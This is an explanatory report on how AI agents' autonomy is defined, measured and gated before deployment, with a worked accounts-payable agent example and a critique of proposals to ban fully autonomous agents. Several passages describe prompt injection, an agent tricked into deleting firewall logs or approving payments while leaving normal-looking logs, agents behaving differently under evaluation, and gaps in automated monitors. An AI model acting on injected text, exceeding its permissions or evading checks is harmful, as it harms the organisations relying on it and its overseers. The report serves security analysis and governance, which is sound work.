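# Autonomy levels, deployment thresholds and threat modelling for AI agents

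## What autonomy, deployment and a threat model mean

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. Companies use agents to write computer code, handle customer requests, monitor mailboxes and, less often, move money. Coding is the most common use so far. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface. Before an organisation deploys an agent, it must decide how much the agent may do without a person, and what evidence to base that decision on.

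The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording is awkward for discussing levels of autonomy because it builds independence into the definition, so an agent that stops for permission before every step would hardly count as one. In its usage study, Anthropic used a simpler definition that covers any AI system with tools that let it act. This leaves open how independently the agent works, which is what an organisation has to decide.

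### The parts of an agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists the parts of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority first issued this voluntary guidance in January and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), revised it in May with case studies from companies. The central part is the model, usually a large language model. Its instructions, written in ordinary language, set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier work. Tools connect the model to other systems, so that it can search a database, write a file or make a payment. The model can also plan a series of steps for a task and revise them along the way.

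These parts work in a loop. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, combines the instructions, the goal and any relevant notes in memory into text and passes it to the model. The model generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details it needs ("look up purchase order 1182"). The scaffolding executes the call, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model. The loop continues until the model generates a final answer, the software reaches a limit on steps, or a person interrupts.

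A simple chatbot generates text once, and a person reads it and decides whether to act on it. An agent's output goes to a machine that carries it out. NIST, the US standards institute, drew a similar line in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covered systems able to cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and left out chatbots that nobody has set up to act on their own. The line is a little blurry in practice, since a chatbot that searches the web is already calling a tool. It matters more whether a tool can only read or can also write. A computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser as a person would, is at the far end of this range because, as IMDA points out, it can do whatever a human could do there without a tool built for the specific job.

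### Autonomy, capability and privilege

Autonomy, capability and privilege are worth distinguishing, though writers on agents often use the words interchangeably. IMDA, for instance, gives "capabilities" as another name for the range of actions an agent has permission to take. Autonomy is how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without human involvement. Capability is what the agent can do when it tries. Privilege is what its accounts, credentials and tools technically allow it to do.

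Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, and they give two examples to show that it differs from privilege. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, and which runs in the background all day doing large volumes of sums unsupervised, has high autonomy but almost no privilege. It can still do harm by getting a sum wrong, but it cannot delete a file or send an email. An agent that has many tools but stops to consult its user before continuing has far more privilege and much less autonomy.

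Capability can also vary independently of autonomy. An agent built on a highly capable model may have to consult its user before each action, while one built on a fairly weak model may run unattended because its task is narrow. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with five versions of an imaginary research assistant. All five have the same model, tools and computer, and they differ only in the user's role, which ranges from directing all the work to just observing.

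Some usage data also support this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the median stretch lasted only about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect a jump with each better model if autonomy simply followed capability. Anthropic also had Claude score individual agent actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The exact scores deserve little weight, because they are a model's guesses and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, but it is hard to dispute the basic pattern that an agent can be very independent and fairly harmless.

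The damage an agent does often comes from its privileges. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider with no special rights tells the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Permission to delete the logs is enough for this to happen; the model doesn't have to be clever or run unsupervised for long.

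The separation has a limit. Privilege is what the agent's credentials allow today, but a sufficiently capable agent might find a password in a stray file and use it, or combine two harmless tools to do something nobody planned for. A list of official permissions therefore becomes a less reliable guide to what an agent could reach as the agent becomes more capable.

### Deployment and its stages

Deploying an agent means putting it to use. For the company that builds the underlying model, this is closer to a series of overlapping stages than a single event. During training, the developer adjusts the model, in part by having it practise tasks with tools. Testing measures what the model can do and how it behaves, and it continues through all the stages. In internal deployment, the company uses the model itself, before or without releasing it publicly. Staff might have it write code or run experiments.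 A limited release gives access to selected customers, and a general release opens it to anyone who signs up.

An organisation that buys an agent goes through a shorter version of the deployment process. IMDA recommends testing the agent before deployment, then rolling it out gradually with continuous monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate favours expanding the agent's access and autonomy in phases and scaling them back if something fails.

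A deployment threshold sets conditions that must be met before an agent can be put into use. The threshold may apply to testing, internal deployment or general release, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a company promises not to release a model with some dangerous ability until it has certain safeguards in place. If "release" means general release, the promise doesn't cover internal deployment, when the company's own staff may be running the model with access to valuable systems. It doesn't cover testing either, even though an agent under test with working tools and an internet connection can affect the outside world just as a released one can, unless the test environment contains it.

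An early threshold covers more of an agent's life but rests on weaker evidence. Before an agent has done any real work, nobody knows much about how it will behave in use, and IMDA accepts that organisations cannot anticipate every risk upfront. Test results help, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A single threshold may therefore not be enough.

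Who has to act also depends on the stage. Only the developer can apply a threshold to training or internal deployment. The accounts department of a firm that rents the finished product can decide which tools to connect and when a person must approve an action, but little else.

### What a threat model is

A threat model is a structured account of a system, what can go wrong in it, and what is done about each threat. The practice comes from software security, where Microsoft staff did much of the early work from about 1999. The usual way to organise one is through four questions credited to Adam Shostack, a security consultant and former Microsoft engineer:

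1. "What are we working on?" (a description of the system)
2. "What can go wrong?" (a list of threats to it)
3. "What are we going to do about it?" (a response to each threat)
4. "Did we do a good job?" (a look back over the other three answers)

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that he arrived at the wording of the four questions over about eight years and that people who rephrase them tend to lose something. He uses "working on" because "building" invites a team to analyse the entire system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. He replaced an earlier "you" with "we" because "you" made security sound like an outside consultant's job. Teams commonly answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them, though Shostack accepts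 other kinds of picture.

The second question is deliberately loose so that people who don't know security jargon can answer it. Those who want more structure can use a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types. The third allows four kinds of response: a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it (perhaps by dropping the feature), transfer it to someone else, or accept it. The fourth began as a fairly mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found, recorded and fixed threats. Shostack later valued it more as a chance for a team to reflect on whether the work was effective and worth the time. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, he and fourteen other practitioners soften it to "Did we do a good enough job?"

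Shostack says threat modelling may be done once the team has found the problems and is tracking them, and treats fixing them as separate work. A company could therefore have a finished threat model and a long list of unfixed problems. Anyone who wants to make a "completed" threat model a condition of deployment will have to say whether the problems must also be fixed.

### Four terms from security

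A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees, such as the point where email from strangers enters a company's systems.

Prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. He explains that this is so hard to stop because, in the loop described above, instructions and retrieved documents reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Older attacks that smuggle commands into a database have a clean fix because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart, which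 a language model cannot do.

A confused deputy is a program with more authority than its user, who tricks it into misusing that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a commercial computing service that would write debugging output to a file the user chose. This is dangerous because the program writes with its own permissions, not the user's. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

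Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied and that a named person accepts. If David C is right, every agent that reads outside text carries some. He suggests that where an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, the job may not suit a language model.

### An example: the accounts-payable agent

Later sections return to this invented example of an agent that pays bills for a mid-sized company. Vendors email about 400 invoices a month. The agent reads each one and checks it against the company's purchase orders. It keeps notes in memory on matters such as a vendor's usual bank details or a past dispute. It pays invoices of up to $5,000 on its own and asks a clerk to approve anything larger. It records its actions in an audit log.

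This is modest automation, but if every invoice in a month came in at the limit, the company would pay out $2 million without a clerk looking at any of it. "Pays up to $5,000 alone" describes the agent's autonomy, but not whether the payment system would refuse a $50,000 transfer or whether the only obstacle is a sentence in the agent's instructions. If it is only a sentence, the agent's privilege is far larger than its autonomy, and a successful prompt injection could cause it to make payments far above $5,000.

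The agent's job also conflicts with a rule of thumb that David C passes on from other practitioners: when a language model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This agent reads email from outside the company and then makes payments, but a stranger who emails the company should not be able to make payments from its bank account. The Australian Signals Directorate describes something close to the bad outcome, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, approves payments with the agent's authority, and leaves logs that look normal.

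Whoever signs off on this agent must answer three questions. The first is how to define levels of autonomy, given that the agent pays small bills on its own but needs permission for large ones. The second is whether to base the deployment threshold on a fixed upper limit for all agents, a permitted level chosen for this agent, or the dangerous capabilities of its underlying model. Official advice differs on this point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents kept to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while IMDA mentions human approval for payments above a set amount as one ordinary way to run an agent. The third is whether the company must complete a threat model before the agent starts paying bills.

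## How levels of autonomy are defined and measured

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that ranks agents by how much they do without a human. Researchers and companies have published many such scales, which measure different things, so the accounts-payable agent can rank near the top of one and in the middle of another. Anyone told that an agent is "level 4" needs to know which scale was used and how the level was determined.

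### Scales from before AI agents

The oldest scale still in common use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything until handing the job to the computer to carry out. At levels 2 to 4 the computer goes from offering options to recommending or selecting one, but the human still decides. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. It always reports back at level 7 and reports only on request at level 8. At level 9 it decides whether to tell the human, and at level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

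*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single number for a system's level of automation with a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A system could therefore be rated as gathering and analysing data almost alone while a person made every decision.

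The best-known scale today is the car industry's J3016 standard, from the engineering society SAE. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, credits it with giving regulators, manufacturers and insurers a shared vocabulary. Level 0 means no automation. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both while the driver constantly watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4 nobody has to take over within those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive itself anywhere. SAE assigns the level to the feature in use, not the car, so the same car may be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in town.

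In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged the department to abandon autonomy levels. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks attributes this to the fact that published levels "rarely agree", but the board had deeper objections. It thought levels drew attention to the machine, when designers should be working out how the machine and its operator would divide the work. Levels also implied that a vehicle runs at one setting for an entire mission, but a drone might fly a planned route by itself while an operator controls its camera, which puts it at two levels at once. The board wanted designers to record which functions belonged to the human and which to the computer, and how that division changed during a mission.

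### Three scales for AI agents

Most later scales for AI agents again rate autonomy with a single number. Feng and colleagues define each level by the role left to the user and specify the controls that the agent's designers must provide at that level. Their examples describe products as they were in June 2025.

- L1, operator: the user plans the work and the agent helps when called on. It may suggest an action, but it needs approval before carrying it out. Microsoft Copilot is an example.
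- L2, collaborator: user and agent both plan and carry out parts of the task. The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any point, so the two need a way to hand control back and forth and a shared view of progress. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, belongs here.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over. Google's Gemini Deep Research works like this.
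- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can choose in advance which actions need approval. The coding agent Devin is an example.
- L5, observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other way to intervene. Voyager, an experimental agent that plays Minecraft, is at this level.

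Agents near both ends of this scale may need approval, which makes the scale harder to apply than it looks. An L1 agent needs approval before it acts, and so does an L4 agent whose user has asked to approve everything. They differ in who does the planning. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an L1 agent that takes its orders from a second agent has a low autonomy level even though there may be no human involved.

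*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four authors at the AI company Hugging Face, ranks systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls and illustrates each level with a line or two of code.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow; the program just prints its output | Everything |
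| Router | Which branch of the program runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

The code for a router is an if-else statement in which the model picks the branch. For a multi-step agent, it is a loop that runs until the model's output ends it. The top level matters most because Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop agents of that kind, but their definition of it is inconsistent. Their list of levels defines it as any system whose model creates and executes new code. That would include ordinary coding agents, even one whose user approves every script before it runs. Elsewhere they describe it as writing and executing code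 "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude a coding agent confined to a sealed test machine.

A company that has to decide what to allow may care less about either the user's role or the program's structure. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose a scale for internal reviews at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. Their Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, records what the organisation authorises an agent to do:

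- A1, "hands on": the agent performs one bounded task each time a person calls it.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out a workflow under supervision. Each action needs a person's approval, must be reversible, or must come with some way to limit the damage.
- A4, "mind on": people set the goals and constraints beforehand and stay available for exceptions. They don't approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible.
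- A5, "mind off": people write the policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

The order of the lower levels is a little odd, since an A1 agent executes small tasks while an A2 agent only advises. The higher levels depend largely on whether an agent's actions can be reversed. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible, because someone can restore the earlier version, but they don't treat an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process that way. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

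Zheng and colleagues pair this with a separate scale for capability. A C1 system is a model or tool that returns a result when called, and a C2 system can reason well enough to advise. A C3 system is a "junior operator" that completes tasks people define, while a C4 system is a "senior operator" that plans how to reach an open-ended goal. A C5 system can run an entire operation. Capability sets a ceiling on permission, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. They also say that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their list of ceilings doesn't include this exception.

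Several other scales exist. Reavis, head of the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, proposes six levels as a draft for discussion. At level 0 the AI only informs people. At level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 a person approves a whole plan. At level 3 the agent acts alone within set boundaries and passes everything else to a human. At level 4 people monitor the agent and step in when something looks wrong. At level 5 the agent sets its own goals, and Reavis considers this level unsuitable for any company to deploy today.

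Lassiter and Bent collect more scales. The one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has four steps: the system recommends, acts if a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts with no human involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels used for driving automation, moving from an agent that automates a single task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. Morris and colleagues (2023) name their levels after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. "Consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of their scale but to the human at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, so people using different scales can easily misunderstand each other.

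### The accounts-payable agent on each scale

This table places the agent, with its $5,000 limit and its audit log, on five of the scales.

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | 8 for small payments, 5 for large | It pays small bills and leaves a record for anyone who looks; it pays large ones if the clerk approves |
| Feng and colleagues (L1 to L5) | L4 | The clerk has a role only when a payment exceeds a preset limit |
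| Mitchell and colleagues (five levels) | Multi-step agent, the fourth | The model chooses each step and when to stop, but cannot write and run new code |
| Zheng and colleagues (A1 to A5) | A4 for small payments, A3 for large | Nobody approves the small payments, and bank transfers are hard to reverse |
| Reavis (0 to 5) | 3 | It acts alone up to a sum of money and refers the rest to a human |

Reavis's level 3 fits best, because one of his examples is an agent that approves expenses of up to $1,000 and escalates anything larger.

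The $5,000 limit doesn't affect the agent's level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. If the company lowered the limit to zero, the clerk would approve all 400 invoices a month, but the software would still be a multi-step agent. If the engineers instead replaced the loop with a fixed script in which the model reads an invoice and picks "pay" or "flag", the agent would drop two levels to router, even though just as much money would leave the company without human review. Feng and colleagues' scale takes the clerk's involvement into account, but only roughly, because the agent is at L4 whether the limit is $5 or $5 million.

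An agent's autonomy level on the ExxonMobil scale depends partly on factors outside the agent. If the company held every payment for a day and let the clerk cancel it, small payments would become reversible, and the agent would move from A4 to A3 without any change to the model. A reviewer could reasonably rate the agent C3, because it completes a task that people have defined for it. Under the capability ceiling, a C3 agent may not run at A4, so the company would have to add the one-day hold or something similar before using the agent at all.

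### Testing how much help an agent needs

All the levels in that table came from a description of the agent. Checking whether a real agent matches its description takes more work. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored for success. Time-horizon tests, which estimate the length of task a model can finish, also measure capability. Feng and colleagues object that such benchmarks cannot reveal a design decision, and they illustrate this with five versions of one research assistant.

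They propose what they call an assisted evaluation. A user, either a person or another AI agent, stands by to help and keeps a record of every contribution. The evaluators choose some tasks and a pass threshold T, which is the accuracy or completion rate that counts as success. Then they proceed as follows:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is L5.
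2. If it falls short, the user begins to take part in ways typical of L4, by approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the user moves on to L3 interactions, such as offering expertise, and keeps adding involvement each round until the agent reaches T.
3. The evaluators examine the record of the user's involvement when the agent passed, and match it to a level.

Establishing that an agent is L1 takes five rounds, which could be expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect. The evaluators then rerun the agent with less help if it passes or more help if it fails. The results could support certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. Feng and colleagues only sketch this procedure and report no trials of it.

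A trial could give the accounts-payable agent different levels in different months, even though its design stayed the same. Suppose the task is to process a month's 400 invoices, T is 95%, and any invoice left waiting for an answer counts as a failure. If 40 invoices exceed $5,000, the agent can handle at most 360 alone, or 90%. It fails the first round, passes once the clerk starts approving payments, and is rated L4, which seems right. But if only 12 invoices exceed the limit, the agent can score 97% with nobody there. The evaluators would then have to rate it L5, the level for agents with no means of human involvement beyond an off-switch.

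Feng and colleagues say that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure measures how little it *needs* to pass. These amounts are the same for an agent that asks for help only when it cannot manage alone, but they differ for one that asks because its designers told it to, however competent it is.

The opposite mismatch can occur when an agent built to work entirely alone makes many mistakes. It fails the first round, and the later rounds require approvals and advice that it has no way to receive. The evaluators could add a chat window, but they would then be testing a different system.

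Assisted evaluation therefore seems to test an agent's capability, graded by the amount of help, more than its design. An L5 result for an agent that normally asks permission is still a useful warning that the agent would carry on competently if somebody removed the approval step or approved everything without reading. To learn about the design, evaluators could also run the agent in its ordinary configuration, with a user available from the start, and count how often it asks.

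Lassiter and Bent list the human intervention rate as a safety metric. It is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, for instance by giving approval or undoing something. The accounts-payable agent's rate would be at least 10% in the month with 40 large invoices. A related metric divides the total number of interventions by the total number of steps the agent took. A low intervention rate might mean that the agent rarely needs correcting or that nobody is checking.

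### Reading the code

Evaluators can also assess an agent's autonomy without running it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) scores an agent's orchestration code, or scaffolding, for impact (what the agent's actions can affect) and oversight (what opportunities people have to watch or intervene). The paper demonstrates the method on applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source agent framework. Inspecting code costs less than a live test and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during the evaluation.

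Inspecting the code also answers some questions better than an assisted evaluation does. An inspector could probably find out within an hour whether the accounts-payable agent's $5,000 limit is enforced in the payment code or only stated in the model's instructions. An assisted evaluation might never reveal this, because a model may follow the instruction in every test and ignore it later, after reading a malicious email. Mitchell and colleagues' levels suit inspection particularly well, since each corresponds to a code pattern that an engineer can recognise.

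Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but note that it misses the interaction between the user and the agent. This is a serious gap for agents that run on language models, because much of their behaviour comes from the model rather than the surrounding code. If an agent is instructed to ask the clerk "when something looks unusual", reading the code won't show whether that produces fifty questions a month or none. An evaluator would want to read the code to see which controls exist, then run the agent to see how they work in practice. Reavis doesn't specify what a proper audit of an autonomy level would look like, but he insists that boundaries need technical enforcement. He calls a policy confining an agent to test systems "meaningless" if the agent has access to the live ones and nothing stops it from using them.

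### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs, which rates the work rather than the agent. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem and devise, build, test and deploy a solution by itself.

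Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, so Claude still usually collaborated under close direction.

Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how much Claude had done. Even an unbiased rater could give an agent too much credit if it saw only written records, which capture everything the agent produces but may miss a conversation in which two engineers settled what to try. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, along with the lack of a standard method. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its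 key metrics.

Using work records at least avoids the problems of asking people for their impressions. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised a survey on model use that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

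Claude doesn't have a single autonomy level, so even flawless ratings wouldn't reveal one. The same agent might work at AL3 in the morning and AL4 in the afternoon, depending on how much an engineer delegates. The rise since February probably reflects both better models and staff who have learned to delegate more, but the headline figure doesn't separate the two.

"A human supervises" can also describe a wide range of arrangements. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and sent people about 50 high-priority cases a week. These figures don't capture all the human supervision, since the engineers who set the tasks presumably look at the results too, but people can hardly be watching each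 step of that many agents.

### What a single level leaves out

The Defense Science Board's complaint about drones applies to AI agents too. The accounts-payable agent has two levels on two of the five scales in the table above because it treats small and large payments differently. Reavis considers this an open question. He says a system might warrant level 3 for some actions and level 1 for others, but he is unsure how to record that without making the scale unwieldy. He also raises the possibility that an agent's level could change, dropping from 3 to 1 when monitoring detects an anomaly or during a security incident.

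Levels also go out of date. Feng and colleagues point out that a new tool for changing a database gives an agent new occasions to seek approval, and that moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard changes which tasks it and its user can hand to each other. The agent should be reassessed after either change. Combining agents can also raise the level of autonomy. Zheng and colleagues describe a data-repair system at ExxonMobil in which each component agent is C3. Together, the agents can take an instruction to "find and fix data gaps", diagnose the cause and start a repair. This makes the whole system C4, so a reviewer who checked the components one at a time would have underrated it.

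And a level is no guide to privilege. The Cloud Security Alliance's method for scoring AI risk treats autonomy as one of four factors, beside access permissions, the importance of the system and how far the damage could spread. A company that wanted to follow the Defense Science Board's advice could keep a list of actions instead of a single level. For the accounts-payable agent it might begin like this:

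| Action | Who approves it | What to check about privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and match them to purchase orders | Nobody | Which mailboxes and records the agent can open |
| Save a vendor's bank details in memory | Nobody | Whether the agent can overwrite details that a person has verified |
| Pay up to $5,000 | Nobody | Whether the payment system caps the daily total |
| Pay more than $5,000 | The clerk | Whether the payment system refuses a transfer without the clerk's approval |

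The row about bank details would be the easiest to miss if the agent were just labelled "L4". Saving a note seems routine, so nobody would think to send it to the clerk. But the agent may later take the account number for a payment from that note, so a clerk who carefully approves a $12,000 invoice could be sending the money to an account that the agent copied from a forged email the week before.

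## The case for ruling out full autonomy, and whether human approval works

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as they give up more control. This assumes that the control people keep is at least partly effective. Most of the evidence on that point is newer than their paper, and it is discouraging about the most common kind of control, in which a person approves each action.

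### The argument for a ban

The argument for ruling out full autonomy is strongest when the harm can't be undone. Language models make mistakes and can handle the same request differently on two occasions. A person who reads each output before anything happens can correct the mistakes they find. But when an agent takes ten steps in a row, an error in the second step affects the other eight, and the damage may be permanent by the time somebody looks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publicly share intimate information, which nobody could take back. Autonomous surgeons and missile systems leave even less room for correction.

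An agent that writes its own code is also harder to restrict. At lower levels of autonomy, developers wrote the functions that the agent can call, so they can work out the worst things it could do and block some of them, for instance by cutting off its communication with outsiders. An agent that can create new functions has no fixed list for developers to check, and it can keep producing processes that they didn't anticipate and their guardrails don't cover.

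A ban would also give up little if semi-autonomous agents provide most of the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. If the gain is small and the possible loss is permanent, nobody needs to know the exact probability of that loss to prefer a system that a person can stop. The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the separate warning systems and found the error.

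### What a review of values can establish

Mitchell and colleagues based these conclusions on a review of definitions, marketing material, industry surveys, case studies and news articles about agents. They identified fourteen values that came up in them, such as accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. For each value, they judged whether more autonomy increases the risk, brings both risks and benefits, or passes on a weakness of the underlying model. An appendix covers all fourteen values at all five levels of their scale. The entries for accuracy range from factual errors that people can easily check to an agent that acts on "entirely fictional scenarios" with no possibility of correction.

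The paper is a good catalogue of how harm might come about, but a review like this can't show how often the harm occurs or how large it is, because nobody ran the same agent at two levels and compared the results. Part of the trend follows from the definitions, since the levels rank agents by how much control people have ceded and several of the risks amount to people having less control. The appendix also lists benefits at the top level, including "potential breakthrough solutions" for the climate, which is hard to reconcile with finding no clear benefit.

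A bigger problem with the ban is that evidence of risk rising steadily with autonomy is a reason to prefer less autonomy at every level, but not to forbid the top level and permit the one just below it. Justifying the ban requires a jump in risk between those two levels. The best candidate for such a jump is the ability to write new code, so it matters a great deal which code-writing agents the ban covers.

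In the February 2026 study of agent use described earlier, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface. Claude judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000 calls, to be irreversible. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so most of these calls were probably far less serious than a missile launch. But rare actions can still cause most of the harm, and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened after a call.

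### Where the line falls

The paper defines a fully autonomous agent in two ways, broadly in its list of levels and narrowly with the words "beyond predefined constraints". A ban on fully autonomous agents would cover very different systems today under each definition.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs the coding agent in "auto mode" across its research and engineering teams. In this mode, no person approves individual steps. An automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Nuro's agents work overnight to improve scores on the company's evaluations, and by morning they have pull requests (proposed code changes) ready for engineers to review.

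| Arrangement | If the ban covers all agents that write and run new code | If it covers only those "beyond predefined constraints" |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent whose user approves every script | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Nuro's overnight agents | Forbidden | Allowed, if the classifier counts as a constraint |
| Coding agent with no permission checks, on a sealed test machine | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
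| The same agent on a laptop that holds live passwords | Forbidden | Forbidden, on most readings |
| The accounts-payable agent | Allowed | Allowed |

The broad definition would outlaw the most common use of agents, even when a person reads every line first. Mitchell and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they support semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

The narrow definition depends on what counts as a constraint. Every program runs under an account with some limits, so if any limit is enough, the ban forbids almost nothing. If a constraint has to hold whatever the agent tries, Nuro's classifier doesn't qualify, because it missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's testing. A workable rule would probably fall between these and forbid an agent from running its own code wherever nothing outside the model limits what that code can reach. Even this rule would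 affect a good deal of current practice, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, though some of those presumably run on isolated machines.

Neither definition covers the accounts-payable agent, because its tools are fixed. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. A ban based on whether an agent writes code would not cover that risk, so another rule would be needed to address it.

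### Replies to the ban

One reply is that full autonomy is harmless in a sealed environment. An unsupervised agent playing Minecraft can ruin only a game, and researchers have to build autonomous agents to learn how they fail. The paper's title rules out even this, since it opposes developing such agents as well as using them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that skipping permission checks can have destructive results and that nobody should do it outside an isolated environment. The reply is a good one, but it holds only if the environment is actually sealed. The agent's work also usually has to leave the environment to be useful, and a human or automated check is needed when it does.

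Another reply is that human intervention sometimes makes results worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use in decisions. It also reviews research on how well people do this, which found that they often override an algorithm's advice in the wrong cases, so the final decisions can be less accurate than the advice. Those algorithms mostly produce scores and recommendations and don't act by themselves. For agents, Anthropic reports that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is weak because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. At most it is evidence for using an automated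 check instead of a human one, not for having no check.

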